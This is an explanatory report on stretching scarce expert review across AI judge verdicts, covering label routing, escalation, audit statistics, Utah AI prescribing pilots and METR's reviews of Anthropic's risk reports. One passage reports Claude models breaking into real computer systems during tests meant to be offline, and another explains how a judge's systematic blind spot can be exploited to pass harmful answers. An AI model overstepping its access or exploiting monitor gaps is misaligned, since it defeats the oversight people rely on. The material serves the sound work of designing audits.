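Rubrics save the most expert time when many outputs share the same criteria. An expert who spends an hour on a rubric for 10,000 answers to one exam question spends about a third of a second per answer. If the 10,000 answers are to different questions, most of that saving disappears. The expert also writes the rubric before seeing most of the outputs, so someone still has to look at outputs to find what the rubric missed.

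### Predicting where a human label helps

A router decides in advance which items go to people. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one for the preference labels used to train reward models. They collected a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, called MultiPref, and had both crowdworkers and a language model label every pair. They could then mix human and AI labels in any proportion and see which mixture produced the best reward model.

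Training a reward model on every possible mixture would take far too long, so the router predicts the results. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a summary for the research institute Ai2, describes the method:

1. The researchers describe each pair by features such as the length of the prompt, how similar the two answers are, and how many requirements the user sets.
2. They train reward models on a number of different mixtures and score each model on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer.
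3. They fit a quadratic equation that predicts the score from the number of pairs with each feature that went to people.
4. They use the equation to predict scores for many untried mixtures, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

The value of a human label is the change in the predicted score when one more pair of that kind goes to people. Suppose the equation for moderately complex prompts is

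score = 70 + 2h − 0.2h²

where h is the number of such prompts, in hundreds, that people label. (These numbers are invented.) The first hundred human labels raise the score by 1.8 points and the fifth hundred by only 0.2. The score peaks at 75 with 500 human labels, and with 1,000 it is back at 70. A curve like this can arise when people label some of the pairs less reliably than the AI does.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. For MultiPref, a model trained with human labels on about 37% of the pairs beat one trained with human labels on all of them. The router also worked on preference datasets it was not trained on and with other base models.

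The gain on RewardBench probably overstates the benefit of mixing, because the researchers chose the mixture for its predicted score on that same test. The mixture still did 2% to 3% better on a fairer measure, in which they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers.

Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. If so, the result depends on the labellers' expertise. The study used crowdworkers, and specialists might add most on the hardest prompts, where crowdworkers add little. The AI labels came from GPT-4. With a current model as the judge, human labels would probably help most on harder prompts than they did here, and the 37% would probably shrink. The study doesn't report testing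 either change, so the 37% isn't a reliable figure for developers to copy.

A router of this kind predicts which kinds of item benefit from human labels on average, but it can't detect whether the AI's label on a particular item is wrong. It might leave a one-line question about a drug dose to the AI because the question looks simple, even if the AI gets it dangerously wrong. Building the router also required both human and AI labels for the whole dataset, which is expensive when the human labellers are experts.

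*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), developed to label products in online retail, avoids most of that initial cost. For each item, it estimates whether a model can label it directly, needs to reason first, or is unreliable either way, in which case a person should decide. A company can start with a fixed budget for human review and use the resulting labels to improve the router and the written rules. The study treats human verdicts as correct but acknowledges that people can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules. Its results come from one company's workflow, where the rules were already written down, so they may not carry over to medicine or law.

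### Escalating uncertain cases

Unlike a router such as Miranda's, escalation uses the judge's own verdict on each item. Some escalation systems turn to a stronger AI judge before people. In experiments with Jev, a cheap judge that returns only probabilities, Jev sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. The share it sent depended heavily on the task. Li and colleagues report 25% on RewardBench and 65% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, mathematics and code. On two new sets of questions with right and wrong answers, Jev sent 74% to GPT-6, and the two together were exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone.

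If experts replaced GPT-6 as the reviewer, escalating 74% of 10,000 outputs would require 7,400 expert reviews. A developer who can pay for only 500 would have to accept most of the judge's uncertain verdicts without review. Escalation therefore saves the most expert time on easy work, where expert review is least needed.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of setting the threshold from the 100 or so labelled cases they recommend. Choosing the threshold that looked best on those cases had about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a lower limit on accuracy instead of the best estimate, to allow for chance in the sample, cut that risk to about 5%.

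Some methods guarantee a level of agreement with people, much like the error limit that Badshah and colleagues calculate. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes one by Jaehun Jung and colleagues for choices between two answers. The paper extends the idea to more than two answers by first narrowing them to a shortlist and then choosing automatically only where that is safe. Such a guarantee limits how often the accepted verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

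Escalation never reveals those errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that other AI judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. The figure was 86.5% for Perplexity's Decider, a second judge of the same type.

Escalating to another AI judge also added little accuracy in that study. Even with the best thresholds, chosen after seeing the right answers, the combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Some of the shared errors may be differences in rating convention, since most of the AI judges rated answers lower than people did on most of the tests with graded scales. But a developer who wants verdicts that match people's would still need people to discover those differences.

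### 500 reviews for 10,000 outputs

Suppose an AI judge has checked 10,000 medical answers and 210 of its verdicts are wrong. The developer can pay for 500 expert reviews. Of the 210 errors, 60 are among the 200 verdicts the judge is least sure of, 10 are among the next 300, and 140 are among the 9,500 on which it is confident.

| Use of the 500 reviews | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong verdicts left | What the developer learns about the rest |
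|---|---|---|---|
| All on the least certain verdicts | 70 | 140 | Nothing |
| 200 on the least certain, 300 on a random sample of the others | About 65 | About 145 | About 1.5% are wrong |
| All on a random sample | About 10 | About 200 | About 2% are wrong |

Splitting the reviews corrects about five fewer errors than putting them all into escalation, but it lets the developer find out that well over a hundred errors remain. The estimate is rough, because five errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%. The errors may be more useful than the rate. If three of the five concern patients with kidney disease, the developer can have experts review every answer about kidney disease, or add a criterion to the rubric.

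Now suppose that the experts find no error in the random sample of 300. The earlier formula for error-free verdicts then gives the highest error rate, e, that the result leaves plausible:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the 9,800 verdicts outside the escalated group are wrong, which could still mean up to 97 wrong verdicts. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 reviews without an error, six times the whole budget.

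An average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group of answers. If all 97 errors were in 200 answers about children's doses, the judge would be wrong on nearly half of those answers. A developer who worries about a particular group can sample it separately.

### Why the limit fails under a search

The 1% limit holds for outputs that resemble the ones the experts sampled, but a person looking for the judge's errors will submit different ones. Suppose that in all 97 wrong verdicts, the judge approved an answer that cites an invented guideline. Someone who discovers this can submit 1,000 more such answers, and the judge will approve every one. The error rate on these answers is 100%, even though the audit's result was correct when the experts produced it.

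A new random sample can reveal the problem once it is common. If 1,000 answers that exploit the error are added to the original 10,000, about 10% of the verdicts are wrong, and a new sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors. Training against a judge tends to make such an error common, so sampling outputs at several points during training should catch it. But a person who wants one harmful answer needs to succeed only once, and a random sample of 300 from 10,001 outputs has a 3% chance of including that answer. To guard against such a person, the developer also needs human testers who search for errors.

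The developer can also weaken the limit without any attacker. Suppose experts find two errors in the 300 cases and the developer changes the judge until it gets both right. The same cases will now show no errors, but because the developer fitted the judge to them, the revised judge needs a new sample.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Patients send photographs and health information through an app. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of human review:

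- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- For about 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

According to some accounts, the second stage ends at the 500th patient overall. But Zaid Fadul, the company's medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers about 500 patients after the first 100.

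The first stage both measures error and prevents harm, because a physician can stop a bad prescription. It should reveal a common fault quickly. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4% of the new ones, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 100 patients would be under 2%. If they agreed with all 100, the upper 95% confidence limit on the disagreement rate would still be about 3%.

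Rare harms are likely to go undetected in all three stages. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing among the first 600, and a weekly sample would seldom include it later. In the second and third stages, the physician also sees the prescription after the patient does.

Nolla reduces this risk mostly by limiting what the system can do. It chooses from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Patients also report their progress every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. These check-ins may be as valuable as the physicians' reviews, because they show whether the treatment worked, which a physician reading a prescription can only predict.

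According to the two articles, review decreases after a certain number of patients, rather than after the error rate falls below a set level. A stricter design would require both the number of patients and the lower error rate, and would restore full review whenever the company changed the model or admitted a new group of patients. Fadul hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as 13, and results from adults would not fully show how well it works for them.

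An older Utah pilot shows why the early stage matters. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first stage, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

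Physicians therefore disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. At the same rate, and with one request per patient, about 65 of the 1,000 patients in the next stage would get a renewal that a physician would not have approved. Some of these disagreements may be matters of opinion, and the sample was small. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has started an independent review. Nolla's adviser is likewise on the team that oversees its pilot, and the company sends the state monthly figures on patients and outcomes.

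### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside experts can also check a developer's argument that its AI is safe, which may rest on many AI verdicts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models' behaviour is "very unlikely". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. People at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also reviewed it.

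Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

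METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk is low, but the most important finding is why it is low. If the reason is that the models can't do much harm, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. It might last longer if the risk were low because the safeguards worked.

Access to information also affected the reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked from that document alone and describe their review as fairly light. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had little means of checking the evidence itself. Anthropic shared extensive further data with METR for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November.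 METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's warning thresholds.

Outside review can lead a developer to correct its work. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version and prepared an updated review to cover the changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. An AI agent searched about 141,000 test transcripts, and the company announced three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

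A random audit would almost certainly have missed these incidents. If three of 141,000 transcripts contain one, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Errors this rare and serious require a targeted search, and someone has to check what the search covers.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about incidents like the known ones, but a search that misses up to about half of such incidents could still have found all four.

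Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

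The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, and METR can't stop a model's release. The record on independence is better than Gyges's argument suggests. The October review was critical, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. However, an unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, and readers can't see how much.

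### Cost and the supply of experts

In most specialised work, the price of the AI judge hardly matters because expert time costs so much more. At the prices Li and colleagues paid, GPT-6 would judge 10,000 short outputs for about $122 and Jev for about 44 cents. If an expert review takes an hour, as comparisons in GDPval did, and costs $100, then 500 reviews cost $50,000 and take one person more than 12 working weeks. Replacing GPT-6 with Jev would save about $122, little more than the cost of one expert review. A cheaper judge matters when a developer makes millions of judgements without people, since each million would cost about $12,000 with GPT-6.

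If an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to measure the model's accuracy. Better use of each expert's time may save more. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, researchers relabelled a set of preference pairs in several ways and compared the results with labels that people had already verified. On objective tasks, people without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, and AI labelling guided by people matched them 87% of the time. Showing the AI similar examples that people had labelled raised this to 93%. On subjective tasks, guided AI labelling was only one percentage point better than people alone. The process that produced the verified labels also used AI tools, which probably favours the combined methods.

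Money can't quickly increase the number of experts. Utah approved the acne pilot partly because it has a shortage of health workers, and Fadul argues that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma instead of routine acne. The physicians who review AI prescriptions come from the same limited supply. The pilot saves physicians time only if reviewing a prescription is much quicker than seeing the patient, or if they review a small share of the prescriptions. So the shortage that motivates using AI also creates pressure to reduce review, and that pressure will be strongest in the fields with the fewest experts.

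### Whether reviewers keep their skill and attention

Reviewers may get worse at the work as AI takes over the routine cases. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the everyday practice that prepared them.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that physicians can lose skill quickly when they work with AI. After four centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Trainees may face a larger problem than experienced doctors, because they learn from routine cases and may never acquire the skill.

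Even skilled reviewers can miss errors, because people tend to overlook things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a target such as a tool. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An expert who audits a good AI judge has a similar task, since only 1 in 100 verdicts may be wrong. The size of the effect may differ for medical answers, which are read rather than searched like images.

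Shuffling the random sample and the escalated cases into one pile can help. In the example with 500 reviews, the random sample contains about 5 errors in 300 cases and the escalated group contains 60 in 200. In the combined pile, about 13% of the cases are errors, and the expert isn't shown which ones the AI was unsure of. The expert can also write down a verdict before seeing the judge's, which makes it harder to simply agree with the judge.

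A developer can measure how attentive reviewers are by planting known errors among the cases they review. Suppose they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. If they then find no errors in a random sample of 300 cases, the rate of errors they would notice is below 1%, so the true error rate is below about 1% / 0.7, or 1.4%. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since the true catch rate could be between about 46% and 88%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the developer can copy only the kinds of error that someone has already found.
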